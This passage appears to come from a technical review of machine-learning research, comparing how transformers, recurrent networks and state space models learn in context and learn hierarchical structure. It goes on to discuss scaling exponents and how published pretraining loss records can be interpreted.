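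Tree-grams, which combine neighbours step by step, did better than other n-gram methods at short contexts, which shows that a hierarchical description of text can be efficient. However, part of this success comes from the added transformer components. Removing one of them, a small neural network in each layer, raised the loss by about 0.12 with the same number of parameters.

The experiments provide no evidence for a particular tree. Das and colleagues trained models with seven tree shapes, and all reached nearly the same loss. In another experiment, a model could choose among 36,720 shapes for contexts of n = 32. It concentrated on a few, and removing up to about 95 per cent of the possible merges hardly affected its predictions. But the preferred shapes depended on the random seed, and Das and colleagues draw no linguistic conclusions from them. If English grammar had determined the choice,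 we would expect different runs to prefer similar shapes.

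## Do transformers and recurrent networks learn the same thing from bursty data?

Bursty sequences with many rare classes led transformers to learn in context. If these properties are enough, a recurrent network trained on the same sequences should learn in context too. Chan and colleagues tested this by replacing the transformer with classic recurrent networks and keeping the rest of the experiment unchanged.

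A transformer can look back at any labelled image in the context, but a recurrent network has to carry what it will need later in a fixed-size memory. A plain recurrent network (RNN) rewrites this whole memory at every step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has gates that control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much new input it adds.

### Classic recurrent networks on the bursty task

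The training data had 1,600 classes, and 90 per cent of the sequences were bursty. The recurrent networks had the same depth and width as the transformers and roughly as many parameters. With 12 layers, for example, the transformer had about 831,000 and the LSTM about 628,000. For each architecture, the researchers tried 15 random combinations of training settings with 2 layers and 15 more with 12 layers.

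None of the 60 recurrent runs rose above chance on the in-context test. A bias toward storing labels in the weights doesn't explain this, because the transformers did as well as the recurrent networks or slightly better on the in-weights test. Chan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs both the right data and the right architecture.

### Thirteen architectures on the same task

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, repeated the experiment with 13 architectures and 1,512 training runs. The architectures included the RNN, the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The others were two transformers, two convolutional networks and six newer designs, including the state space models S4 and Mamba and a related network called RetNet. In every run, the network got nearly every training answer right, so it had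 learned to use the context, to recall stored labels, or both.

On average, S4, RetNet, the convolutional networks and the three classic recurrent networks relied on stored labels, even when every training sequence was bursty. RetNet learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs. But in its best run, every architecture except one of the convolutional networks learned in context. The table shows the best run's accuracy on the in-context test for several architectures when 90 per cent of training sequences were bursty. Guessing gives 0.50.

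| Architecture | Highest accuracy | Accuracy after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-type transformer | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2-type transformer | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Mamba | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GRU | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| RNN | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The scores of 0.67 and 0.68 are modest but probably not noise, because the best runs of all 13 architectures stayed between 0.46 and 0.54 when none of the training sequences were bursty. In-context learning later faded in all three classic recurrent networks, as it often does in transformers.

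Lee and colleagues attribute the recurrent networks' successes to luck in the choice of training settings. The rarity of these successes could also explain why Chan and colleagues saw none. If an LSTM succeeded as rarely as RetNet, in 2 runs out of 108, 30 runs would have a 57 per cent chance of producing no successes. Chan and colleagues also did not test the GRU, which was the most successful of the three.

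### What a network can learn and what it usually learns

The best run shows what an architecture can learn, so a single good run is enough to refute the claim that recurrent networks cannot learn in context. A developer needs the average over many runs to know what to expect from the next one, because the average shows what the architecture usually learns.

The gap between the two also appeared when stored labels were no help. In associative recall, each sequence pairs symbols anew at random, so a network can only find the answer in the context. For example, the right answer after "a 1, b 3, c 2, b" is 3. Lee and colleagues trained all 13 architectures on this task. With a vocabulary of 40 symbols and 31 pairs in the context, average accuracy was 0.16 for the LSTM, 0.24 for the GRU, and about 0.80 for Mamba, RetNet and the LLaMA-type transformer, though the best LSTM reached 0.74.

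The classic recurrent networks therefore had trouble learning to use the context even when they had no alternative. RetNet, by contrast, was among the best at associative recall, yet it nearly always relied on stored labels in the bursty task, where either stored labels or the context gave the right answer. A bias towards memorising is a plausible explanation for RetNet's behaviour.

### LSTMs that infer a hidden topic

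LSTMs can learn in context more readily on other kinds of data. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) generated documents in which a hidden "concept" determines how the text continues. Short biographies, for example, usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer the concept from the text so far.

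Formally, each concept is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each one. The ideal prediction averages over the possible concepts, written θ:

p(output | prompt) = Σ_θ p(output | prompt, θ) p(θ | prompt).

Suppose a prompt contains several names, each followed by a nationality, and ends with another name. Each example is evidence about the concept. If two concepts start out equally likely and each example is twice as probable under the right one, then after ten examples the right one is 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely as the other. The average is then almost entirely the right concept's prediction.

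Real prompts also contain unnatural transitions, such as a nationality followed by an unrelated name. Xie and colleagues proved that the ideal predictor still reaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, if each example carries enough information about the hidden concept to outweigh these transitions. In experiments, both transformers and LSTMs trained on data with hidden concepts learned in context. Removing the concepts from the training data showed that in-context learning depended on them.

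This explanation relies on the data alone, because the proof assumes that the network has learned the distribution of the documents perfectly. The experiments did not fully support that assumption. Larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, so the data and the loss did not determine how well a network could learn from a prompt.

The task may suit an LSTM because it requires little memory. The network has to carry forward little more than a running estimate of how well each concept fits, and those concepts appeared in training. The character task, by contrast, requires it to remember which new label belongs to which new image. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not establish the cause.

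### How gating can favour stored labels

Most modern recurrent networks also use gating, which sets how fast their memory of earlier input fades. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Importance of Gating* that this fading can lead a network to store labels even when its memory has ample room for the context.

Their theory uses a task with K fixed items, each of which has a usual label, +1 or −1. Every context shows some of these items with their labels, but each label is flipped with probability e. The query is one of the items in the context, and the right answer is the label shown there, even if it was flipped. A network that has memorised the usual labels is right with probability 1 − e, and it can do better only by reading the context.

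The network is a simplified version of one Mamba layer. It compares the query with every earlier item, and a fraction r of the matching item's signal survives until the query. If the network keeps a fraction c of its memory at each step, then r = c^n for an item n steps back. The network's score for the right answer is

z = ±(1 + r)u + rv,

where u is the strength of the stored label and v is how strongly the network reads labels from the context. The sign is plus if the context shows the usual label and minus if it shows the flipped one. (Tong and colleagues write P for K, α for r and ε for e.)

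Both strengths start at zero. At the beginning of training, the two parts of the score grow at these rates:

- Stored label: (1 − 2e)(1 + r)²/(2K)
- Label read from the context: r²/2

A larger number of items K slows only memorisation. The network learns an item's label only from examples where that item is the query, which are one in K, but every example trains it to read from the context. Flipped labels also slow memorisation, because they undo part of what the network has stored. Fading hurts reading from the context because a smaller r weakens both the effect of v on the answer and the training signal that strengthens v.

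When r is small, reading from the context grows faster if r exceeds about

√((1 − 2e)/K).

For K = 100 and e = 0.1, this threshold is 0.089. Suppose the relevant item is 10 steps back. A network that keeps 80 per cent of its memory per step has r = 0.8^10 = 0.107, which is above the threshold, so it first learns to use the context. A network that keeps 70 per cent has r = 0.028, and memorisation initially grows about 11 times as fast as reading from the context.

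Changing the data can reverse this outcome without any change to the network, as the table shows.

| Memory kept per step | r at distance 10 | 100 items (threshold 0.089) | 1,600 items (threshold 0.022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.107 | Context first | Context first |
| 70% | 0.028 | Stored labels first | Context first |

The theory agrees with the finding that more classes favour in-context learning and also predicts that the number of classes needed depends on how fast the network forgets.

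### Escaping from memorisation

A network that starts by memorising does not stay there forever. Once it knows the usual labels, its remaining errors come from flipped ones, and these errors slowly strengthen v. Training also gradually weakens the gating, which raises r and speeds up the process. If r is small at the start, the time until reading from the context overtakes memorisation is of order

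1/(r log(1/r)).

This time grows very quickly with distance. For a network that initially keeps 70 per cent of its memory per step, moving the relevant item from 10 to 20 steps back makes the wait about 18 times as long, and moving it from 10 to 40 makes it about 11,000 times as long. In practice, training would end long before that, and the network would appear unable to learn in context.

The derivation leaves out some small terms and assumes that the network memorises the labels completely before anything else happens. Escape times in trained versions of the simplified network closely followed the predicted pattern.

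Tong and colleagues then used a harder task with up to 512 key-value pairs in the context. Each value consisted of 8 tokens, and each token had a 10 per cent chance of differing from its usual form. Memorising the usual values therefore gave the complete answer in 0.9^8, or 43 per cent, of cases. When the queried pairs were near the beginning of the context, networks with weak initial gating reached perfect accuracy. Networks with stronger initial gating stayed at 43 per cent for longer, and those with the strongest gating stayed there throughout the experiment.

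### Why weak gating is not always better

A network that forgets nothing also keeps everything irrelevant. In the simplified network, each item is a random vector of d numbers. Two different items are never completely dissimilar, so every other item in the context adds a little noise to the answer. With random labels and no fading, the error rate is approximately

Φ(−√(d/(n − 1))),

where n is the number of items in the context and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 100, the error rate is about 2 per cent with 26 items, 16 per cent with 101 items and 46 per cent with 10,001 items, which is close to guessing.

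Fading limits the noise because distant items no longer contribute much, but it also makes those items impossible to retrieve. Let τ be the number of steps after which a signal falls to about 37 per cent of its original strength. In very long contexts, the network can reliably retrieve a label only up to a distance proportional to τ log(d/τ). Strong gating therefore lets a network handle contexts much longer than those it trained on, as long as the relevant item is recent.

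Experiments confirmed this trade-off. In one task, networks had to find the right logical rule in a list and give its name. When the most relevant rule came last, networks with strong gating that were trained on lists of up to 8 rules still worked perfectly on much longer lists, while networks with weak gating became less accurate. Weak gating was better when the names changed from one example to the next and the right rule could be far from the query.

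### Changing the gating in a language model

Tong and colleagues tested the idea on a practical task, calling software tools. They used Mamba language models with 1.5 billion parameters, already trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Before training the models further on tool calls, the researchers multiplied their memory's decay rate by a constant. Each test prompt described a set of tools and a user's request, and the model had to write a correct call to the right tool. The most relevant tools came first in the list, far from the end of the prompt.

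Models with weaker gating were moderately more accurate. They also made fewer calls to tools that were not in the prompt, an error one would expect from a model that relies on its weights. The results improved when the gating was even weaker than what the models had learned from ordinary text.

The theory also predicted that stronger gating would help when the list of tools was longer than in training, but it did not help over the range tested. All the Mamba models handled these longer lists better than a transformer with 2 billion parameters, which did well only at the lengths it had trained on. Tong and colleagues do not recommend weaker gating as a general remedy, because gating often helps with long contexts.

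### Does gating explain the results on bursty data?

Burstiness should help a network with a fading memory because it brings the correct label closer to the query. In the character task, when the context has one image of the query's class, that image's label is on average 8 tokens before the query. With three such images, as in a bursty sequence, the nearest label is on average only 3.5 tokens away. A network that keeps 70 per cent of its memory per token would retain about 6 per cent of the signal over 8 tokens, but 29 per cent over 3.5 tokens.

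The same calculation suggests that gating is not the main reason LSTMs failed. With 1,600 classes and no flipped labels, the threshold for r is 0.025. At a distance of 3.5 tokens, r falls below this only if the network loses about two-thirds of its memory at every token. The simplified theory would therefore predict that most LSTMs start by learning to use the context.

However, the simplified network can compare the query with earlier items before any training. An LSTM has to learn this comparison while also learning to recognise the characters. It did poorly on average at associative recall, where it could not memorise, which suggests that learning the comparison is a large part of the difficulty. Gating may better explain the results for RetNet, which can use the context well but rarely does so when it can memorise instead. Lee and colleagues suspect that RetNet favours recent input, though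 they suspect the same of RWKV, a similar design that learned in context more readily.

### Finding one item among many

A fixed-size memory limits a network when the context contains many items it might need. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) analyses a task in which R different keys keep recurring, each time with new data. To make a prediction, a network has to find the most recent data for one key and combine them with what it has learned from the rest of the sequence.

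A transformer keeps the earlier tokens, so its representations only need to be distinct enough to tell the keys apart. The width this requires grows as log R, where R is the number of keys. A state space model has to store the latest data for every key separately, because any key could come next. For the models the proof covers, the required memory grows almost in proportion to R. Going from 64 to 128 keys therefore adds a small constant to the width a transformer needs but roughly doubles the memory a state space model needs.

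Experiments with practical networks showed the same pattern as R varied from 8 to 128. The target was to close 80 per cent of the gap between a predictor that ignores the history and an ideal one. The transformer needed a width of 10 to 24 to reach this target for every R. Mamba-2 needed a width that grew rapidly with R, and it sometimes missed the target at every width tested.

Mamba-2 had the advantage instead when the relevant data always lay a fixed number of steps back. The smallest successful transformer used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2. Mamba-2 has a short convolution, a filter that combines each token with a few tokens before it, and a filter of 17 tokens was enough to reach data 16 steps back.

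These limits are unlikely to matter for the original bursty task, whose context holds only eight labelled images, but they would for a long document that mentions hundreds of people, any of whom might appear again.

### Similar accuracy from different mechanisms

Two networks may both find the right answer in the context and still work differently inside. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, using associative recall with 32 pairs in the context and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. The best transformers gave the right answer a probability of 100 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for Based, which alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and 90 per cent for the best Mamba networks.

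To see how the networks did this, the researchers altered the relevant key in the context, which made the right answer much less likely. They then restored the network's original activity at a single position between its two layers and checked whether the answer came back. Take the sequence "A 2, C 3, F 9" with the query C:

- In transformers and Based, restoring the activity at the 3 brought the answer back. The first layer had attached a description of C to the 3, as in an induction head.
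- In most Mamba networks, restoring the activity at the query brought the answer back. The first layer had already looked up the answer by itself.

In that single Mamba layer, the short convolution carried the information about C forward, usually to the next key, F, and the recurrent part then retrieved it from there. Mamba did not learn the task when the convolution covered fewer than two tokens. Arora and colleagues still count this mechanism as a form of induction because the network first links the key with its value and then retrieves the link.

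The mechanism also depended on the data. The researchers generated sentences from a random grammar and tested the models on the relation between a symbol and the symbols it governs, which can be several tokens apart. Mamba matched or outperformed every other architecture on this hierarchical task. Without short convolutions, it still gave the right answer a probability of 93 per cent, but now used the same two-layer procedure as a transformer. This modified network had failed completely on associative recall, where keys and values are always adjacent.

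Rankings of architectures can also change with the size of a task. Lee and colleagues used a vocabulary of 40 symbols and found that H3, another relative of state space models, did as well in its best run as any architecture they tested. Arora and colleagues used 8,192 symbols and found that H3 never gave the right answer a probability above 2 per cent.

### Data, architecture and initialisation

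Every architecture that Lee and colleagues tested on the character task needed some bursty training sequences, which repeat items within the context, to learn in context. The need for repetition therefore does not depend on attention.

The amount of repetition needed for in-context learning depends on the network. When half of the sequences were bursty, the LLaMA-type transformer strongly favoured in-context learning, but the GPT-2-type transformer did not. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the two networks represent token positions differently. Dividing networks into transformers and recurrent networks therefore misses some relevant differences, especially as Mamba behaved more like the transformers than like the LSTM.

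Some differences that appear to come from architecture come partly from initialisation, the values of a network's parameters before training. Arda and colleagues trained one-layer networks to estimate a hidden quantity from a series of noisy observations. In one version of the task, the ideal predictor gives all past observations equal weight, and Mamba-2 accumulated 1.9 times as much excess error as the transformer. In another, the ideal predictor gives older observations less weight, and the transformer accumulated 4.3 times as much as Mamba-2. The researchers then chose starting values that pushed each network towards the weighting needed for the version it had done worse on, and both gaps largely closed.

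Both architectures could thus represent either solution, but from ordinary starting values each more readily learned the one that suited its design. The gating results support this, since the initial rate of forgetting can determine whether a network learns to use the context within a realistic training time. Better starting values would not remove the limit on how many separate items a fixed-size memory can hold.

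It is still unclear how much initialisation contributed to the failures of LSTMs and GRUs that Chan and colleagues observed on bursty data. A direct test would vary how much of their memory these networks keep at the start of training and count how many runs learn in context. If most runs succeeded when the networks started out forgetting more slowly, the failures would be due largely to the starting values. If success remained rare, the more likely obstacle would be learning to compare the query with what the network has stored.

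## Do architecture and training objective change how fast hierarchy is learned?

On bursty data, the design of a recurrent network and its starting values affected whether it learned to use the context at all. Transformers and deep convolutional networks both find the hidden symbols in data from the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), but the number of examples they need for each level of the tree depends on the architecture and on what the network has to predict.

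### Reusing what was learned at one position

A transformer trained to predict only the last token of an RHM string needs about v m^(2ℓ+1)/(1−f) examples to infer hidden symbols up to depth ℓ. The exponent is 2ℓ+1 because the path from the last token to the most distant tokens the model uses passes through 2ℓ+1 production rules, and each rule multiplies the required data by m.

There is a way to shorten the path. The RHM applies the same rules at every position, so a learner can find the synonyms in the group of tokens nearest to the last one, where correlations are strongest, and use them everywhere else. A convolutional network does this automatically, because it slides the same filters over the whole input. Once it has turned all the tokens into hidden symbols, it can correlate the last token with distant hidden symbols instead of distant tokens. This removes ℓ−1 rules from the far side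 of the path and leaves ℓ+2, so the threshold becomes

v m^(ℓ+2)/(1−f).

The table compares the two thresholds for v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2.

| Depth ℓ | Preceding tokens in use | Transformer: rules on the path | Transformer: examples | Convolutional network: rules on the path | Convolutional network: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1,365 | 3 | 1,365 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 21,800 | 4 | 5,500 |
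| 3 | 15 | 7 | 350,000 | 5 | 21,800 |

Learning each further level multiplies the excess loss by f in both networks, but requires m² times as much data in a transformer and m times as much in a convolutional network. The convolutional network's loss exponent is therefore log(1/f)/log m, twice the transformer's. In the example, the exponent is 1 for the convolutional network and 1/2 for the transformer. To reduce the excess loss by a factor of 64, the convolutional network needs 64 times as much data and the transformer needs 4,096 times as much.

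Cagnetta and colleagues tested this in 2025 with four-layer networks on trees with four levels. The losses of both kinds of network passed through the same plateaus, but the convolutional network moved through them much faster. Its excess loss followed the predicted power law for several other values of v and m.

### Optimiser, locality and shared weights

The researchers had trained the convolutional networks with plain gradient descent and the transformers with Adam, so the optimiser might have caused the difference. To test this, they also trained a transformer with plain gradient descent. It learned more slowly by a constant factor, but its excess loss fell with the same exponent as with Adam.

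A second control separated the effect of reading small patches of the input from the effect of sharing weights across positions. The researchers trained a locally connected network, which reads small patches as a convolutional network does but has separate weights at every position. They used a grammar with v = 24 and m = 6. For ℓ = 2, the theory predicts a threshold of about 41,000 examples with shared weights and 249,000 without. For ℓ = 3, the predicted thresholds are 249,000 and 9 million.

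The first two drops in the locally connected network's loss came at about the same time as the convolutional network's. The third came noticeably later and the fourth later still. Multiplying the number of training steps by a constant made this later part of the curve coincide with the transformer's. The improvement in the exponent therefore seems to come from sharing weights, since reading small patches is not enough to produce it.

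Transformers also apply the same weights at every position, but they have no built-in grouping of neighbouring tokens, which is a likely reason for their slower progress. The transformers in this experiment identified each position by a separate learned vector, so what they learned about one group of tokens did not automatically apply to another.

The convolutional network also had the advantage of being built to match the tree, with one layer per level and non-overlapping filters that each covered exactly the s symbols a rule produces. Nobody could build such a network for English, because its phrases vary in length. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention may be better suited to trees of varying shape.

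### Predicting hidden symbols instead of tokens

The largest language models train on 10^13 to 10^14 tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as a child encounters before speaking like an adult. Korchinski and colleagues investigated whether predicting raw tokens causes part of this gap. Some methods, such as data2vec, instead train a network to predict its own internal representation of the missing part of an input.

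A token is a poor target for learning the upper levels of a tree, because it is many rules away from the symbols there. The path becomes shorter if the target is itself a hidden symbol, on the same level as the strings that the learner is trying to group. It then has three rules at every level, like the path between two cousins at the bottom. Each level needs only about

v m³/(1−f)

examples, or 1,365 in the running example, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. The same examples serve for all levels.

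Korchinski and colleagues first proved this for a simple algorithm that finds synonyms by counting, level by level, as in classification. It counts how often each symbol appears at a particular place in a neighbouring string on the same level, rather than how often a string occurs with each label.

The proof requires that all permitted strings are about equally common and that different hidden symbols have clearly different surroundings. The algorithm cannot find the class at the top of the tree, because there is no neighbouring string to compare. But a learner that knows everything below the top needs only on the order of vm labelled examples to identify the classes. With v = 16 and m = 4, that is about 64 examples, compared with about 4,096 to learn a four-level tree with 16 classes from labels alone.

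The paper also builds a neural network from a stack of modules that each predict neighbouring symbols and then group the predictions. In experiments with different values of m, the number of examples needed grew as m^(3.1±0.3) for the algorithm and as about m^2.9 for the network. The network needed the same number of examples as the depth of the tree rose from three to seven levels. Its scaling with m was also the same when each module learned only from its own errors, without any signal from the modules above.

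### How data2vec climbs the tree

Data2vec uses two copies of a transformer, called the student and the teacher, and has no explicit grouping step. The student receives a string with 15 per cent of its tokens masked, and the teacher receives the complete string. The student learns to predict the teacher's internal activity at the masked positions, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

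At first, the teacher's activity reflects little more than the tokens, so the student learns the lowest hidden symbols, as it would by predicting tokens. The teacher's weights then catch up with the student's, and the student has to predict these symbols too. This makes the next level as easy to learn as the first, and the process repeats up the tree.

In trees with four levels, the number of examples that data2vec needed grew as about m^2.8. Transformers that predicted the masked tokens themselves followed the theoretical law for that task, v m^(L+1), which grows as m^5 for four levels. Doubling m therefore multiplies the data needed by 32 with token prediction, but by about 8 if data2vec follows its theoretical m³ scaling. Both methods used transformers of the same size on the same kind of data, so the training objective must have caused the difference.

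Korchinski and colleagues also compared how the student responded to synonyms and to unrelated strings. The student began to treat synonyms alike at all three hidden levels below the top once it had on the order of v m³ examples. But networks that predict tokens learn the levels at widely separated training-set sizes, and these steps add up to the power law in the loss. If all levels became learnable at the same size, the loss would have one steep drop instead. The power law in the RHM therefore depends on the prediction task as well as on the data.

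The explanation of data2vec is not a proof, because it assumes that the teacher's activity represents the learned symbols in a simple form and that training picks up every correlation as soon as it is detectable. The researchers checked the first assumption in experiments. The theory also covers only fixed trees with unambiguous rules. For real data, the researchers propose training the same architecture on growing amounts of data, once with data2vec and once with next-token prediction. They expect a large gap between the two when data are scarce, and the same hidden representations when data are plentiful.

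### Does the convolutional advantage depend on the task?

The result for masked tokens also complicates the comparison between convolutional networks and transformers. In a four-level tree, the highest hidden symbols below the root have depth ℓ = 3. The transformers followed a v m^5 law, which matches the convolutional threshold for this depth, but transformers that predict only the last token need on the order of v m^7.

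The position of the targets could explain this. When training masks tokens throughout the string, every group of tokens has a target close by, so a transformer can learn the synonyms at each position directly. When the network predicts only the last token, most groups are far from the target, and the network does much better if it can transfer what it learned near the end of the string. If this explanation is right, weight sharing improves the exponent mainly when only the last token is predicted, which is unusual because ordinary language models predict tokens at every position. One could test this directly by training all three architectures on the same RHM strings, once with targets only at the end and once with targets at every position.

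### Do different networks find the same solution?

Networks that learn at different speeds can still end up learning the same things. Cagnetta and colleagues tested a convolutional network as they had tested transformers, by replacing hidden symbols and production rules in its input. Its last layer became sensitive to the hidden symbols in the same order as in the transformers, from the lowest level to the highest. It also became largely insensitive to which synonym expressed each symbol.

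Comparing belief states could extend this to other kinds of data. Suppose a hidden Markov model generates a sequence, as in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and this list of probabilities is its belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the process determines which points occur. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), which Cagnetta and colleagues cite, reports that the internal activity of transformers reproduces such patterns of points.

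These patterns depend only on the process that generates the data, so a recurrent network that predicts equally well could represent them too. If both kinds of network represent them, that would support the view that data determine the solution, but it would not show that both networks need the same number of examples.

In the RHM, a network can predict well from a limited number of examples only if it uses the hierarchy, but real training data often fit more than one rule. A learner that sees "the dog can bark" and "can the dog bark?" could conclude that English forms questions by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires knowledge of the sentence's structure. The two rules give different results only for sentences such as "the dog that can bark has slept", where the first wrongly moves "can" and the second correctly moves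 "has".

Cagnetta and colleagues cite two studies of data that fit both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical explanation. *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020) found that recurrent networks did not consistently prefer the hierarchical one, and *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) found the same for transformers. These results are compatible with the theory of the RHM, in which networks learn correlations when these become detectable and have no built-in preference for trees. But the results also mean that success on RHM data does not establish that a network will interpret ambiguous text hierarchically.

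### The shared-exponent conjecture

In 2026, Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that a broad class of deep architectures has the same data exponent on real text, g/(2b), where g describes how the text's conditional entropy decays and b describes how its token correlations decay. Architectures in the class would differ only in the constant in front of the power law. The class might include state space models and even convolutional networks. The idea comes from physics, where very different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition.

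Such constants can still matter a great deal. With an exponent of 0.185, the value predicted for the TinyStories collection, a network whose excess loss is always 20 per cent higher than another's needs about 2.7 times as much data to reach the same loss. This factor stays the same however much data is used. If one network had an exponent of 0.25 and the other 0.185, the ratio between their excess losses would grow by a factor of 1.8 with every 10,000-fold increase in data.

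The evidence for the conjecture is still thin. Cagnetta and colleagues compared their prediction only with exponents from transformers. Their Mamba models matched the transformers' conditional entropy for short contexts, but this does not show that Mamba's overall loss falls as fast as the transformers' does when more data extend the usable context. Mamba's fixed-size memory could become an obstacle as that context grows.

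The researchers acknowledge that convolutional networks on RHM data are a counterexample in an artificial setting. They doubt that it carries over to next-token prediction on natural language, but they say an undiscovered architecture or learning algorithm might have a larger exponent than transformers. In terms of the properties of text, the convolutional exponent would be g/b, which is 0.37 for TinyStories. The transformers they trained on these stories had exponents of at most about 0.2, even though they predicted a token at every position. It is unclear why transformers showed the faster rate with masked RHM strings but not with TinyStories.

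Researchers could test the conjecture by training several deep architectures on growing samples of the same text, tuning each one for every sample size and making the networks large enough that only the data limit them. Clearly different exponents would count against the conjecture, but "a broad class" is vague enough that its defenders could exclude any architecture that does not fit. The theory's assumption that a network learns quickly within its usable context provides a stricter criterion. If a network meets this assumption and still has an exponent other than g/(2b), defenders cannot dismiss the result by placing that network outside the class.

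### Why OpenAI's loss record does not measure a data exponent

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

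This might look like a change in a scaling law, but the record shows loss against release date and not against the amount of training data. Suppose that data are the only limit and that the excess loss is A P^(−α). Its rate of change over time is then

d log(excess loss)/dt = d log A/dt − α d log P/dt.

The excess loss can fall faster because A shrinks, because developers increase P more quickly, or because α changes. With α = 0.185, for instance, reducing A by 35 per cent has the same effect as using ten times as much data. The record does not separate these causes, and the models' size and computation changed too. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training computation. That plot would be more informative but would still combine the effects of larger networks and more data.

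In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used much more computation. This explanation needs no new scaling law, and gw presents it as the default that other explanations must beat, not as an established fact.

Training text also changes over the years. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of publicly available training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, newer text reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They measured performance on benchmarks because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text. In the theory of Cagnetta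 and colleagues, the power-law exponent depends on the text, so models trained on different collections need not follow the same power law.

The measurements are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The average loss per token depends on this division, and the record may not correct for the change. The change could not easily explain the acceleration in 2026, but it could distort the earlier slope that Cotra and colleagues use for comparison.

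Anthropic's loss curve, published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also shows loss over time. To measure a data exponent, a developer would have to publish the losses of models with the same design, trained on increasingly large samples of the same text, and an estimate of the lowest loss any predictor could reach.
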